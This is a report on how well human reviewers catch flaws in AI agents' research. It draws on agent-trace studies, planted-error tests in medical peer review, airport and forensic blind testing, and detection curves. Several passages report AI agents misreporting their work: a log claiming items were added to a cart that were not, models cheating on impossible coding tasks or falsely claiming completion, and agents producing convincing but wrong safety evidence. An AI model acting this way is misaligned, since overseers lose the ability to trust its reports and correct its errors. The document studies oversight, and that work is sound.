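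In the first study, 12 people supervised the agent on several tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. On another task, a participant believed a log entry saying the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, but the cart contained two. This log was partly the agent's own description, so reading it meant reading another version of the agent's account.

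The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants recognised 39 percent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65 percent with a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. Each format came with different tasks, so the tasks may account for some of the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. The contaminated experiment would look reasonable too, since its process was to filter the data, train a model and test it.

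For the third study, the researchers built an interface that linked such a checklist to the relevant parts of the trace. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, half with the ordinary display and half with the new one. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, of 48 | 35 (73%) | 37 (77%) |
| Wrong answers recognised, of 24 | 13 | 13 |
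| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

The counts in the table are derived from averages published by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. By these counts, the small rise in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms, and sensitivity was 54 percent with either display. The new display saved time, but participants became more confident about the wrong answers they accepted. They were about as sure of those as of the right answers, whereas with the ordinary display they had been less sure of the wrong ones. If reviewers in an audit reacted this way, a developer could no longer use their doubts to decide which approved items to check again.

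The checklist may have caused some of this confidence by giving the agent's mistakes more authority. The researchers wrote its entries by hand but followed the agent's account, so the interface showed a green tick even when the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met. The study is small, however, and the plausible effect on accuracy ranges from a moderate loss to a large gain. Participants could also use the web to redo the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two displays.

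### Summaries are unavoidable, so who should write them?

Raw traces are too long to be a practical alternative to the agent's account. The coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied average 460 recorded entries. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies found even a partly summarised trace repetitive and tiring. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that a list of steps detailed enough to expose an error is overwhelming, while a summary can hide the error.

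The search formula from earlier in the report gives a rough estimate of how much a summary helps. Suppose reviewers need 20 minutes to understand an experiment from its trace, and a summary cuts this to five. The average time needed to find a flaw is still ten minutes, and the team has 20 hours. Without the summary, the best they can do is understand about 34 items and search each for 15 minutes, which gives as much assurance as 27 perfect reviews. With the summary, they can cover 86 items and search each for nine minutes, which is equivalent to 51 perfect reviews. The summary nearly doubles the strength of the audit, provided that reviewers search just as well after reading it. If trust in the summary lowers their sensitivity from 59 percent to less than 31 percent, the audit would be stronger without it.

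A developer can still save reviewers much of the time by having software compile the summary from the log. A program can count training runs, list the files the agent opened and report whether the agent ran the tests. A count of near-identical runs would have drawn attention to the inflated scores in Epoch AI's test. A list of opened files is less conclusive for the contaminated claim, but if it contains no comparison of training and test data, the reviewer knows the check still needs to be done. This software can't explain why the agent did something, so the agent's account is still useful for that, but reviewers should not treat it as evidence that a step took place.

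Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend treating claims about results differently from claims about actions. If an agent writes that it edited a file, the interface can link to the edit. If it writes that a bug is gone, the interface should link to the step that confirmed this, or mark the claim if no such step exists. They also suggest showing which planned steps the agent never carried out.

Participants in the Magentic-UI studies wanted to see what the agent had assumed, what it had searched for and not found, and which other routes it could have taken. Without this information, a reviewer who follows only the agent's links can check only the path the agent took. The interface should also distinguish requirements that someone has confirmed from those the agent reports as met, because showing a green tick for both invites commission errors.

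Another option is to have a different AI model write the summary, so that the agent isn't describing its own work. But in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study, an automated checker that compared agents' claims with the logs accepted 37 of the 63 claims for which the researchers found no support. AI tools that help reviewers search a trace could also be too lenient.

A developer can measure how much its agent's summaries mislead reviewers by withholding them for a random part of the sample. If reviewers flag clearly more items without the summaries, and a second person confirms the extra flags, the summaries have been causing reviewers to miss flaws. Reviewers need enough extra time on the items without summaries to work out what the agent did, or the comparison will mostly measure the effect of rushing. If real flaws are too rare to reveal a difference, the developer could plant the same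 errors in both groups and write the accompanying summaries as an agent that had missed the errors would.

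## Can reviewers judge experiments that are new to them?

A reviewer who ignores the agent's summary and opens the training file can still miss that it contains test problems, and so approve the contaminated claim. Reviewers will only think to compare the file with the test problems if they know the two can overlap. Most machine-learning researchers know this, but a random sample of research actions will also include work on subjects they have never studied, where they don't know the usual mistakes.

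### Planted errors in medical papers

Experts miss most of the errors in a paper, even in their own field. In three studies at medical journals, researchers put known errors into a manuscript and counted how many the peer reviewers mentioned.

Godlee and colleagues (1998) introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, had accepted. They mainly tested whether reviewers would do better if they could not see the authors' names or had to sign their reports, and neither made a difference. In *Who reviews the reviewers?* (1998), William Baxt and colleagues sent the reviewers of an emergency-medicine journal an invented drug trial report containing ten major errors. About two thirds of them did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues analysed a larger trial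 in which *BMJ* reviewers read three papers in turn, each with nine major errors and five minor ones.

| Study | Reviewers | Major errors planted | Share found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 | 8 | about 25% |
| Baxt and colleagues | about 200 | 10 | about 34% |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 607 | 9 | 29% |

The reviewers in the largest trial found 30 percent of the errors in the second paper and 33 percent in the third. They were best at spotting a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, a textbook flaw in a clinical trial, and worse at spotting errors about the study's context. The researchers chose medical records and communication as the papers' topics because they apply in every branch of health care, so unfamiliar subject matter probably explains few of the misses.

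The counts may understate what the reviewers noticed. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, reviewed a *BMJ* paper with eight planted errors without knowing it was a test. She recalled in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that she stopped after listing three fatal flaws and offered to look for more if the editors wanted. But early stopping can't fully explain the missed errors, because reviewers who did not recommend rejection had less reason to stop and still found fewer errors than those who did. Fewer than 40 percent of them mentioned the biased assignment of patients, compared with more than 60 percent of those who recommended rejection.

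Stopping early also matters less in an audit, because a flawed item will often have only one flaw. A reviewer with an independent 24 percent chance of spotting each error will find at least one of nine errors 92 percent of the time, which is enough to reject a very bad paper. The same reviewer will pass an item with one such error 76 percent of the time.

### Training, credentials and familiarity

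The *BMJ* trial, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), also tested whether training helps. It randomly assigned reviewers to a full-day workshop, a self-taught package or no training. On the next paper, two to three months later, the self-taught group found 3.14 of the nine major errors, the workshop group 2.96 and the untrained group 2.13. The researchers call the overall effect of training slight. It would still be useful in an audit, because raising sensitivity from 24 percent (the untrained group) to 33 percent (the workshop group) strengthens a clean result as much as reviewing about 40 percent more items.

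The benefit did not clearly last. On the third paper, about six months after the second, the trained groups found 3.37 and 3.18 errors on average and the untrained group found 2.71. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for each reviewer's first result. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled this trial with three others and found no effect of training on the quality of reports, although the estimate was imprecise and the trials had inconsistent results.

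Credentials are a poor guide to who reviews well. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, compared the backgrounds of 306 reviewers with editors' ratings of 2,856 of their reviews. Most background variables, including academic rank and formal training in statistics or critical appraisal, did not predict higher ratings. However, Schroter and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that people with extended training in epidemiology and statistics reviewed better. Both studies relied on editors' ratings, and an editor can rate a review highly without knowing what it missed.

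Knowing the specific subject seems to help people find errors. In *Error Detection by Industry-Specialized Teams during Sequential Audit Review*, Owhoso, Messier and Lynch (2002) planted errors in working papers and gave them to auditors who specialised in banking or health care. The auditors found more errors when the client was in their own industry. All of them knew how to audit, so the advantage probably came from knowing how a bank's or a hospital's accounts normally look. A reviewer who has trained many small language models has the same kind of knowledge, and may be suspicious of a seven-point gain from data filtering even before checking anything, while someone who has only worked on image generators might not be.

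### Eight people and one agent-written paper

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test on a paper written by AI. DiscoveryAgent is a system of AI agents that carries out research in rounds and saves every step. The team also built "audit agents", which answer a person's questions about that record and point to the relevant code or log. The team tested whether these agents would help machine-learning researchers find errors.

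The test paper described an attempt to predict how mutations change the way proteins work. The researchers had language models propose 75 changes that would make the paper misrepresent the code or the logs. They then removed duplicates, changes that were easy to spot and changes nobody could be expected to find in the time available. This left 36 errors, which a language model wrote into the paper.

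The researchers randomly divided eight people into two groups of four. Everyone received the same corrupted paper and the code, and had an hour to list errors as if reviewing for a conference. One group could search the code by keyword but could not use any AI tools. The other group also had the saved record and an audit agent. A language model then compared each person's findings with the list of planted errors.

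| | Paper and code | Paper, code, record and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 4 |
| Findings reported | 21 | 33 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 (4.8%) | 14 (42.4%) |
| Different planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| Share of the 36 errors found per person | 0.7% | 9.7% |

In the paper, people with the audit agent found fourteen times as many planted errors per person as the first group (3.5 against 0.25). The share of their reported findings that matched a planted error was about nine times as high (42.4 percent against 4.8 percent). The first ratio is larger because they also reported about 1.6 times as many findings (9 × 1.6 is roughly 14).

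Both figures depend on a single success in the first group, where one person found one planted error and the other three found none. If that group had found two, the second group's fourteenfold advantage would have been sevenfold. If each discovery is treated as an independent event, the results are compatible with a true advantage of about two to nearly 600 times. The real uncertainty is greater, because one skilled person can account for several discoveries. The second group very likely did better, but the size of its advantage is unknown.

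The second group had both an AI assistant and a fuller record, so it is impossible to tell which helped more. The first group was also not allowed to use AI tools, whereas most working researchers could ask an ordinary chatbot to search the code for them.

The people without AI reported about five problems each, but 20 of their 21 findings did not match a planted error. The scoring only counted matches, so some of those 20 may be false alarms and some may be real faults in the agent's original paper. The time limit also contributed to the very low share of errors found. To find all 36 in an hour, a person would have had to find one every 100 seconds, whereas the *BMJ* reviewers spent nearly two hours on a paper with nine major errors. But even with the audit agent, people missed about nine in ten planted errors.

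All the planted errors were places where the paper contradicted its own code or logs. Finding such errors mostly takes searching, which AI assistants are good at, but a person still has to judge what they find. One participant disputed an error that the audit agent had flagged, citing evidence in a figure, and the agent withdrew it. AI tools can also miss what is absent from a paper. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, and the seven that no AI system caught were all omissions. The study by Queen and colleagues did not test whether reviewers could recognise a badly designed experiment that the research agent had reported accurately.

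### Would agents' errors be harder to see than people's?

Reviewers can learn the usual mistakes in a field because people keep making the same ones. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that this experience will be less useful when agents do the research. They focus on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. They fear that agents could produce convincing evidence that a dangerous system is safe, even without trying to deceive anyone.

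They divide research tasks into crisp and fuzzy ones. A crisp task has a clear test of success, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what an experiment implies, has no such test, and experts may reasonably disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as judging whether a picture contains a bus. The argument concerns fuzzy tasks on which people make systematic errors.

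On these tasks, the errors that remain after training should mostly be ones people are unlikely to notice, because developers train models partly on human approval. Training makes a model less likely to repeat an error that a rater spots, but it doesn't discourage an error that the rater misses, and the rater's approval may even reinforce it.

Suppose, for example, that an agent makes 100 errors a month, 50 of each of two kinds, and that reviewers catch 80 percent of the first kind and 20 percent of the second. Their overall sensitivity is 50 percent. Training then removes nine tenths of the first kind and none of the second, leaving 55 errors a month, of which reviewers would catch 14. They would miss fewer errors than before (41 instead of 50), but their sensitivity would fall to about 25 percent. A developer who still assumed 50 percent would estimate that the agent made 28 errors a month,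 about half the true number.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to make mistakes that a person would not. An agent setting up a test of whether another model schemes might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to that model. A reviewer could understand this error at once but might never think to look for it. Finally, research on systems more capable than people may depend on concepts or arguments that people can't follow, in which case no amount of reviewing time would be enough.

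Good evidence supports only part of this. Current models make errors and overstate what they have done. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29 percent of attempts. They add that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. Experts can also share a mistaken belief for decades, as physicists did about the ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light.

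The paper predicts that agents' errors will become harder to find than people's. It bases this on reasoning about how training works and does not compare how often reviewers miss errors in human and AI research. Examples of errors that somebody caught cannot confirm or refute the prediction. Testing it would require giving the same reviewers human and agent-written work on the same questions, and having another way to find out which items were flawed. The prediction is most plausible where human approval is the main training signal. Where developers train agents on automatic checks, such as whether a program runs correctly, reviewers' blind spots have less influence on which errors survive.

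Bowkis and colleagues also describe a failure that reviewing items one at a time would not reveal. Ten papers might each give sound evidence that a new model is safe but all depend on the same unproven assumption about how models behave. Someone who treats the papers as independent evidence will be far too confident that the model is safe. In a sampled audit, reviewers could examine all ten, correctly find no flaw in any of them, and leave the mistaken conclusion in place.

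### What rerunning an experiment can settle

But a reviewer doesn't always need to understand an experiment to check it. If an agent reports that a model solved 71 percent of the problems, someone can rerun the test and see whether they get the same number. Computer experiments are easier to rerun than most research because the agent can hand over its code and data.

The errors a rerun reveals depend on how much the reviewer changes. In the invented audit, running the same model on the same 500 problems would give 71 percent again, because the contaminated problems would still be included. Testing both models on problems neither had seen would give about 64 percent for each, so the gain would disappear. A reviewer who ran this second test would find the error even without suspecting contamination.

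| Flaw | Running the same code again | Repeating with new runs or new data |
|---|---|---|
| The write-up gives a number the code did not produce | Reveals it | Usually reveals it |
| The agent reported the luckiest of ten similar runs | Does not reveal it if the random settings are the same | Reveals it |
| Test problems were in the training data | Does not reveal it | Reveals it if the new problems are unseen |
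| The agent defined a key term wrongly | Does not reveal it | Does not reveal it if the definition stays the same |
| The conclusion is broader than the evidence | Does not reveal it | Reveals it only if someone tests the broader claim |

In a study of immune cells from the DiscoveryAgent project, the agent needed to identify paralogs, genes that arose as copies of the same ancestral gene, but it used a wrong definition. It grouped genes whose names began with the same letters, so every gene starting with "CD" counted as one family. CD names mostly mark molecules on the surface of cells and don't imply common ancestry. The error compromised the conclusion of that round of research. A reviewer who knew no biology could have rerun the code, gotten the same numbers and approved the result.

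In the same study, the agent reported that a group of genes it had identified was rich in possible drug targets. Queen and colleagues repeated the analysis with an independent set of targets and initially found the same pattern. They then controlled for how thoroughly scientists had studied each gene, since well-studied genes are more likely to be on lists of targets. The pattern weakened, and only the link to small-molecule drugs held up. The original agent had not considered this explanation. An audit agent ran the new analysis, but a person or an agent first had to think of checking how well studied the genes were.

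Reruns can also be expensive, because repeating a large training run costs about as much as the original. Some claims have no suitable experiment to repeat. Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers can't safely put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm to see whether it would. Developers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much those reveal about the behaviour they care about. Rerunning an honesty test confirms the score without showing whether the test measures honesty.

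### Reviewers who had worked on the same question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had some of the best-qualified people available judge agents' work. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions from two AI papers that were not yet public. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model and additional computing power for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper on the same question as if it were a conference submission.

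Both reviewers rejected the agents' work, scoring one paper 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They rated their own confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. The agents had done all the engineering and supplied a single script that reproduced every result, so a reviewer who only reran the code would have had little to object to. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign in the logs or code that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments.

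The objections were about what the results meant. For one paper, the agent studied how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model had drifted from the data the model was built for. It tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". He also recognised that parts of the agent's work repeated earlier research. On the other paper, about controlling the personas that language models adopt, David Africa objected that the agent seemed to have picked the five main character traits by hand and that one of its measures might be circular.

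AI reviewers had raised many of the same points while the agents were working. The agents received these criticisms in long lists alongside minor ones, gave them all similar weight, and mostly responded by adding caveats. The human experts could tell which problems were fatal, as an auditor must before deciding whether an imperfect item is flawed.

Ordinary conference review rarely matches reviewers to papers this closely. Kirgis and colleagues note that conferences use software to assign papers, often to people who are inexperienced or work on something else. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. With this kind of random disagreement, some reviewers in an audit would pass an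 item that others would flag, even if all of them read it carefully.

The study has no miss rate because nobody knew in advance what was wrong with the agents' two papers. Both were plainly weak, so the results don't show whether the original authors would catch a subtle flaw in a good paper. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some members of the core team disclose that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, but stronger models have appeared since.

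This kind of review would also be hard to scale. Each review took days and relied on someone who had spent months on the same question. At two days each, 200 papers would take one person more than a year and a half. Most research actions are much smaller than a paper, but a reviewer may need the same background to judge one. And once agents choose questions that nobody on the staff has worked on, there may be no original author to ask.

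In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) of Purdue University let groups of agents work on optimisation theory and physical science with no ideas from people. Within weeks, the agents had written more than the two researchers could review in months. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they checked. They say they lack the time to judge the rest and, for some results, "perhaps the ability".

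### Reviewers who no longer run experiments

Expertise also fades without practice. People who now review AI research learned to recognise bad experiments largely by running their own, and agents are taking over that work. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI barely looks at raw code any more, but he can still draw on years of earlier practice that a researcher who starts today may never get.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) collects evidence from other professions. The closest case is colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied several centres that had introduced AI to help spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. After the centres introduced the AI, doctors working without it found at least one adenoma in 22.4 percent of colonoscopies, down from 28.4 percent before.

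Automation bias in its usual form can't explain this fall, since the doctors had no AI output to trust. Loss of skill is a natural explanation, but the study was observational, so the doctors may instead have made less effort without the AI, or the patients may have been different. Gan and Gan accept that neither this study nor the evidence from aviation proves that lack of practice was the cause.

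The aviation studies suggest that mental skills are most at risk. In simulator tests, airline pilots who relied on automation kept their manual control of the aircraft better than the mental skills that manual flight requires. General research on skill retention also finds that mental skills fade faster than physical ones. Among 126 randomly chosen pilots, recent flying predicted performance on a manual landing approach better than total experience did. Reviewing an experiment is entirely mental work, so a reviewer who hasn't run one for two years may be less reliable than their long career suggests.

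Good automated checks can make the problem worse. In a numerical model with invented values, Gan and Gan compare organisations that can pay to keep their staff in practice. With a weaker automated checker, the staff and checker together catch 86.8 percent of errors, and the staff still catch 75 percent when the checker first fails. With the best checker, the organisation catches 99.3 percent and sees no reason to pay for routine practice, but its staff catch only 21.5 percent when that checker fails. For AI research, the equivalent of a failed checker could be a new type of flaw that the automated monitors don't recognise, and people might not realise that only the staff could now catch it.

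Retraining people after such a failure takes time. If staff lose a tenth of their skill each month and new training takes four months to take effect, the organisation has to start with about 37 percent more skill than the minimum it needs.

Some regulators therefore require regular practice. US airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. Nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter, and those who fall short must complete 40 supervised hours before they can resume. All operators also take an operating test every year. Gan and Gan suggest that simulations and exercises could replace some of the routine work if someone checks whether people learn from them. In 2013, the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often, but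 in 2016 a government inspector found that the regulator lacked a good way to tell how often they did.

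## How do inspection fields test reviewers with planted errors?

A developer can test whether its reviewers would catch a bad experiment by giving them work with planted errors, because any such item a reviewer passes is a known miss. Researchers have used planted errors in one-off studies of reviewers, such as medical peer reviewers and DiscoveryAgent. Airports and some crime laboratories plant them in everyday work, and engineers use test pieces with known cracks to rate methods of inspecting aircraft parts.

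### From planted errors to a flaw rate

The organisers, who should not be reviewers themselves, first create the flaws. To plant a contaminated test, they could copy a sound experiment, add test problems to its training file and retrain the model, so that the score, log and write-up all agree. If they changed only the training file, a reviewer might notice that its size differs from the file size in the log, without having to think about contamination. The organisers also have to confirm that the added problems raise the score, because otherwise a reviewer who approved the experiment would hardly have missed a flaw.

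The people running the test put items with planted errors into the normal queue at random positions, in the same format as the rest. Reviewers may know that planted errors exist, as airport screeners do, but not which items contain them. The planted errors should be mixed in with real items because reviewers catch a larger share of errors when errors are common (the prevalence effect), so a separate test full of errors would overstate their sensitivity.

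Reviewers have to write down what is wrong with each item they flag. A reviewer who flags a contaminated experiment because of an unlabelled chart has not caught the contamination. Once the verdict is logged, the organisers withdraw the planted item and leave it out of the count of real flaws. If they altered an item that belongs to the audit sample, someone still has to review the original version.

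Suppose reviewers find 12 of 20 planted errors. Their estimated sensitivity is 60 percent, but the test is small, so the 95 percent interval runs from about 36 to 81 percent. If the same reviewers find no real flaws in 600 audited items, the adjusted rule of three puts the upper limit on the flaw rate at 3 / (600 × 0.6), or about 0.8 percent. If their sensitivity is only 36 percent, the limit rises to about 1.4 percent. In a pool of 40,000 actions, these limits correspond to about 330 and 560 flawed actions. The higher limit is safer to report because it allows for chance in the test as well as in the sample.

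Planted errors also take reviewing time away from real items. The table shows different ways to divide 700 reviews, assuming that reviewers find 60 percent of the planted errors and no real flaws. The last column uses the low end of each interval.

| Planted errors | Real items | 95% interval for sensitivity | Highest flaw rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 680 | 36–81% | 1.2% |
| 50 | 650 | 45–74% | 1.0% |
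| 100 | 600 | 50–70% | 1.0% |
| 200 | 500 | 53–67% | 1.1% |

The best number of planted errors in this calculation is between 50 and 100. Fewer would make the estimate of reviewers' sensitivity too uncertain, and more would leave too few real items. The calculation ignores the work of making the errors, which in AI research could take longer than reviewing them.

### Fake bombs in real luggage

Airport X-ray machines can test screeners automatically through threat image projection, in which a computer inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who sees something suspicious presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the inserted image. US aviation officials hoped the system would make screeners more diligent and record their responses, according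 to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000).

Airports typically project images of threats onto 1 to 4 percent of bags. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million of these projections, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 100 projections per screener were usually enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 percent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. For decisions that affect individuals, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 214 projections on average.

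The average screener saw 345 projected threats in half a year. A research auditor who reviews 200 items a month, with errors planted at the airport's rate of 2.9 percent, would see about 35 in the same period. With so few planted errors per reviewer, a developer could measure a review team as a whole but would struggle to rank its members.

Screeners found a growing share of the projected threats over the four years, eventually about 90 percent. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images. Each of the airport's two libraries held about 1,000 images, and the airport reported replacing at least a tenth of them every year.

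Some projected threats also look unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 screeners rate 600 images for *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022). By these ratings, 34 percent of the images contained a visible fault or an unlikely scenario, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun lying on top of a small purse.

In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same researchers had 83 other screeners search these images. They estimated that screeners were 6.5 percentage points more likely to find a threat if it lay at an odd angle to everything around it. Only about one image in six had this fault, so it raised the overall detection rate by about one point. Excluding simple bags lowered the rate by about ten points, and a real attacker would probably choose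 a cluttered bag.

Airports also run covert tests, in which people try to carry real prohibited items or replicas through the checkpoint. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners found the item in 79 percent of 1,184 such tests. Screeners who did well on projected threats also did better in covert tests, so the projected threats measure a relevant skill. But screeners found a larger share of the projected threats than of the items in covert tests, so a score of 90 percent on projected threats does not mean a screener would catch 90 percent of real ones. The projection system also gives no usable false-alarm rate, because screeners reject many bags for ordinary reasons such as large bottles of liquid.

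### Covert tests that screeners saw coming

US airport screeners failed 67 of 70 covert tests in a round that ABC News reported in 2015. In one, the tester set off an alarm, but the officer who patted him down missed the fake explosive taped to his back. Three passes in 70 tests give a sensitivity of about 4 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 1 to 12 percent. International Airport Review's *'Disturbing' TSA failures laid bare in undercover test* covers another round, for which a source quoted by ABC put the failure rate at around 80 percent.

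John Roth, the inspector general whose office ran the tests, told Congress that the testers were auditors without special training, as Zenko notes in *How Not to Red Team*. The news reports, however, called them "Red Teams", a term for specialists who imitate attackers. The full results are classified, as Roth also told Congress, so outsiders cannot judge how difficult the tests were.

The US tests included items hidden on the body and covered the whole checkpoint, including body searches and scanners. The European figure includes only items in bags that went through an X-ray machine. The difference between 4 percent in the US tests and 79 percent at the European airport therefore does not prove that American screeners are much worse. Any sensitivity measured with planted errors depends on what the testers plant and where they hide it.

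Test results also depend on whether staff recognise the test. In 2015 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, hired a contractor to repeat covert tests that local staff had been running at 40 airports. Screeners did worse when the contractor ran the tests, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. Officials at seven of ten airports told GAO that they had trouble finding testers the screeners would not recognise.

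In early 2018, local testers were still recording higher detection rates at checkpoints than visiting testers, according to GAO's *TSA Covert Testing* (2019). A screener at one airport said staff often knew about a test because local officials always used the same bag. At another airport, the official in charge of testing routinely stood at the checkpoint during tests.

A separate TSA office redesigned its covert tests to avoid these problems. It chooses airports at random and tells the local security director only just before the first test. Its teams test several checkpoints at the same time and then leave, because they can't reliably stop news of the test from spreading. The office decides in advance which results to exclude, such as those of officers who have seen the test item before, and reports a confidence interval with each detection rate.

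Automatic tests can also stop without anyone at headquarters noticing. In 2013, nearly 14 percent of US airports submitted no threat image projection results, partly because some new X-ray machines could not run the software. The TSA has since acted on the recommendation to collect complete results, according to GAO.

### Invented cases in a Houston crime laboratory

Crime laboratories regularly test their analysts on samples with known answers, but the analysts usually know that they are being tested. These open tests measure whether they can get the right answer when they try, but analysts may perform differently in routine work. For *Crisis in Drug Testing* (1985), Hansen, Caudill and Boone sent disguised test samples to 13 US laboratories that tested urine for drugs. They concluded that staff took more care with samples they knew to be tests.

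The Houston Forensic Science Center began mixing invented cases into its normal work in 2015. Its quality division prepares the evidence, and so knows the right answer, then submits it like evidence from a real case. Hundt, Neuman and colleagues describe the programme in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (2020). From 2015 to 2018, the division submitted 973 samples in fields such as toxicology, firearms and fingerprints. Analysts completed 901 of them and recognised only 51 as tests. Counting the recognised tests lets the laboratory check whether the invented cases pass for real ones.

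Houston's firearms results show why test organisers need to decide in advance how to score an uncertain answer. Firearms examiners compare marks on bullets and cartridge cases to judge whether the same gun fired them. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman et al., 2022) reports that examiners made no wrong identifications or eliminations in 51 invented cases. But they answered "inconclusive" in about 40 percent of the comparisons where the true answer was known to be "same gun" or "different gun".

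The error rate is therefore zero if only wrong answers count, and 40 percent if every failure to give the true answer counts. Neither figure is quite fair, because "inconclusive" is the right answer when the marks are too poor to compare. An audit of AI research would have the same problem if reviewers could mark an item as "unsure". That verdict can count as a flag if it sends the item to a second reviewer, but it is a miss if the item is accepted anyway.

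The quality division can blind-test its analysts only on evidence it can fake, and real crime scenes may produce harder cases. It also has to keep the invented evidence from leading to a real investigation or staying in a police database.

### The smallest crack that inspectors reliably find

Engineers who inspect aircraft parts do not use one sensitivity for all flaws, since a long crack is easier to find than a short one. They give inspectors test pieces with cracks of known sizes, along with sound pieces, and plot the share of cracks found against crack size. The result is a probability-of-detection curve. When inspectors record only whether they found a crack, engineers often fit the formula

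POD(*a*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b*₀ + *b*₁ ln *a*)),

where POD is the probability of detection, *a* is the crack's length, and *b*₀ and *b*₁ are numbers that make the curve fit the results.

Suppose the fitted curve gives a 10 percent chance of finding a 0.5 mm crack, 50 percent for 1 mm and 90 percent for 2 mm. The 2 mm estimate is uncertain because a different set of cracks would have produced a slightly different curve. With 60 cracks spread evenly over a suitable range on a logarithmic scale, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on that estimate would be about 2.7 mm. Engineers would rate the method at 2.7 mm, the size at which they can be 95 percent confident that it finds at least 90 percent of cracks. The US Department of Defense's handbook on these tests, MIL-HDBK-1823A (2009), recommends at least 60 flaws when each result is only "found" or "missed".

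A simpler test uses cracks of a single size. If inspectors find all of 29 cracks, engineers can be 95 percent confident that the detection rate is at least 90 percent, because inspectors with a 90 percent detection rate would find all 29 less than 5 percent of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). If they miss one, they must find 45 of 46 to support the same claim.

Test results may not reflect how inspectors perform at work, because a machine-cut notch can look different from a crack that grew in service, and inspectors may be more careful during a test than on a normal shift. A good rating for a method also does not guarantee that a particular inspector will apply it well. In 1989, a cracked engine disk broke apart and led to the crash of United Airlines flight 232 in Iowa. US investigators concluded that the crack had been about half an inch long at the disk's last inspection and that inspectors could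 have detected it.

Aircraft engineers can partly make up for misses by inspecting a part several times while a crack grows. A sampled research action normally gets only one review, and an error in it does not grow over time. The detection curve would still be useful for AI research. A developer could plant contaminated tests in which 2, 5, 10, 20 or 40 percent of the problems also appear in the training data, and plot how often reviewers notice at each level.

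### Making planted research errors realistic

Chan and colleagues propose that AI developers test their oversight in a similar way, by measuring how often it catches an AI system instructed to subvert research.

The easiest way to plant an error in AI research is to change a sentence or number in the write-up. This tests whether reviewers compare the write-up with the results, but not whether they can find a flaw in the experiment. To test that, the organisers have to carry the flaw through the code, data and logs, as in the contaminated experiment above. They also need to plant flaws in long, messy projects, because flaws in simple projects would be too easy to find, just as the simple bags raised detection much more than visible faults in the images did.

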